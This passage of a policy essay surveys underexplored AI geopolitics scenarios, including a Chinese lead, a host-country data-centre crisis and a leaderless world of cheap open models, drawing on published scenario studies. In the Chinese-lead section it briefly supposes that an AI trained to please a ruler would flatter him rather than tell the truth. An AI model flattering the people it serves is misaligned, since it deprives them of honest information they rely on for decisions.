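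If all ten lost access at once, as foreign users did under the June order, the same pool would cover only a fifth of the work. The coalition would need much more capacity of its own to survive that, and raising the money would test its members' commitment long before any confrontation with Washington. A signed pledge of specific data centres and funds, with a penalty for leaving, would be much stronger evidence of that commitment than another declaration of shared values.

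### A clear Chinese lead

OpenAI and RAND have both briefly described a future in which China leads. In RAND's "Authoritarian Advantage", China leads in putting AGI to commercial and social use, and wins influence in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East with surveillance technology and shared computing power. America suffers from unemployment and unrest, and its efforts to stop relying on Chinese factories slow its growth and alienate its allies. Pavel and colleagues suggest that AGI could also solve the "dictator's dilemma", in which subordinates tell a ruler only what he wants to hear. That assumes the AI is honest, and an AI trained to please the ruler might flatter him more skilfully than his subordinates do.

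In the AI Futures Project's variation, China pulls ahead for some weeks with the help of a stolen American model. The Centre for Future Generations didn't ask about a Chinese lead in its yes-or-no questions.

A lasting Chinese lead would probably need three things to happen together. Chinese factories would have to make advanced chips in large numbers, American investment would have to fall enough to leave data centres unfinished, and data from Chinese robots and factories would have to be as valuable as Alibaba's Eddie Wu expects.

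The least explored part of a Chinese lead in AI is its effect on other countries. Chinese companies publish their models partly to win customers from stronger American rivals. Once ahead, they would have less reason to publish, and Beijing would have more reason to stop them. Countries such as Brazil and Indonesia could then lose their supply of newly published Chinese models just as China's models became the best in the world, while American companies, now behind, might start giving theirs away. Early signs of such a lead would be flagship Chinese models trained entirely on Chinese chips, and American developers distilling Chinese models.

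### A crisis that starts in a host country

In the AI Futures Project's variation, Iranian drones hit an American company's data centre in the UAE in December 2027. Russia and China threaten worse, and by the end of the month America and China have signed a treaty that temporarily shuts down most of the world's AI computing power. The host country is only the place where the crisis happens. A version in which its government starts the crisis, perhaps without meaning to, has not been written.

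Voters in a Southeast Asian country, for example, might elect a new government because they are angry about electricity bills. The country hosts data centres where Chinese developers rent American chips. During a heatwave, the government orders the data centres to shut down so that homes have power, and a Chinese company loses months of work on its best model. Beijing suspects that Washington arranged the shutdown and retaliates. Washington sees the retaliation as an unprovoked attack on American property. Both superpowers are now willing to offer the new government a great deal to influence its next decision.

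In three of Oxford's scenarios, unrest in Panama disrupts the canal. In "G Zero", American troops take over the canal, and Beijing stays out in return for fewer American ships in the South China Sea. In "G vs G", the same takeover leads China to restrict exports of critical minerals, and stock markets fall on fears of war. In "G2", the two presidents arrange for American and Chinese companies to run the canal together. How far the local crisis spreads thus depends heavily on existing relations between the superpowers, although neither of them starts it.

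One early sign would be new laws that let host governments seize data centres or switch them off in an emergency. Another would be lenders charging more to finance data centres in countries with power shortages.

### Cheap open models and no leader

Scenarios without a leader in AI usually go badly. In RAND's "The Wild Frontier", chips and models spread so widely that criminals, companies and states all deploy AGI, and governments are overwhelmed. The Centre for Future Generations chose not to write a future with powerful open models and no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse mattered more for policy.

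Economic pressures could plausibly lead to such a world. Sullivan and Feldman point out that if competitors can quickly copy every advance, investors may see their profits vanish and stop funding the companies behind those advances. Progress at the frontier then slows, so followers catch up sooner, and investors have even less reason to pay for the next advance. After a few years, dozens of countries have equally good models.

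If everyone had the same model, a country's influence would depend on what it could do with that model. Reliable electricity, good hospitals, modern factories and strong cyber defences would matter more than a famous AI laboratory. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would restrain very few of the people able to cause harm, so governments would have to rely on policing and defence, or on a treaty with far more members.

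Pavel and colleagues compare the scenario "The Wild Frontier" with American fears in the 1960s that many countries would soon build nuclear weapons. Only nine countries have them today, which shows that states can sometimes stop a technology from spreading. AI is harder to contain because anyone can copy a model's files, while nuclear weapons require rare materials. The clearest early sign of this scenario would be a leading developer cancelling a huge training run because imitators would take the profits.

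### Unwritten or just unlikely?

A future may be missing because sensible writers judged it improbable. *AI 2027* was right to follow the path its forecasters thought most likely, and current figures for computing power make it reasonable to expect one or two leaders. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) argues that AGI's effect on US–China competition has received too little rigorous study. If so, another careful scenario about those two countries might be more useful than a careless one about Malaysia.

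Still, futures are often left out for reasons other than low probability. GO-Science cut 32 combinations to 13 by removing the implausible ones, then had experts vote for the five they found most diverse and interesting. It also deliberately left out largely benign futures. RAND looked for high-impact futures rather than likely ones, and acknowledged that interviewing mostly AI experts could have created blind spots. It quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's warning that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable".

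Futures that are each unlikely can also be likely as a group. If each of the five had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 41%. The actual figure would be somewhat lower because they aren't fully independent. For example, a coalition would be more likely if an ally were cut off.

The objection is strongest against a clear Chinese lead in the next few years, because China has little computing power and Huawei makes few chips. It also applies somewhat to the coalition, whose members would have to pay before they benefited. It is weakest against an ally being cut off and a crisis in a host country, since milder versions of both happened in 2026.
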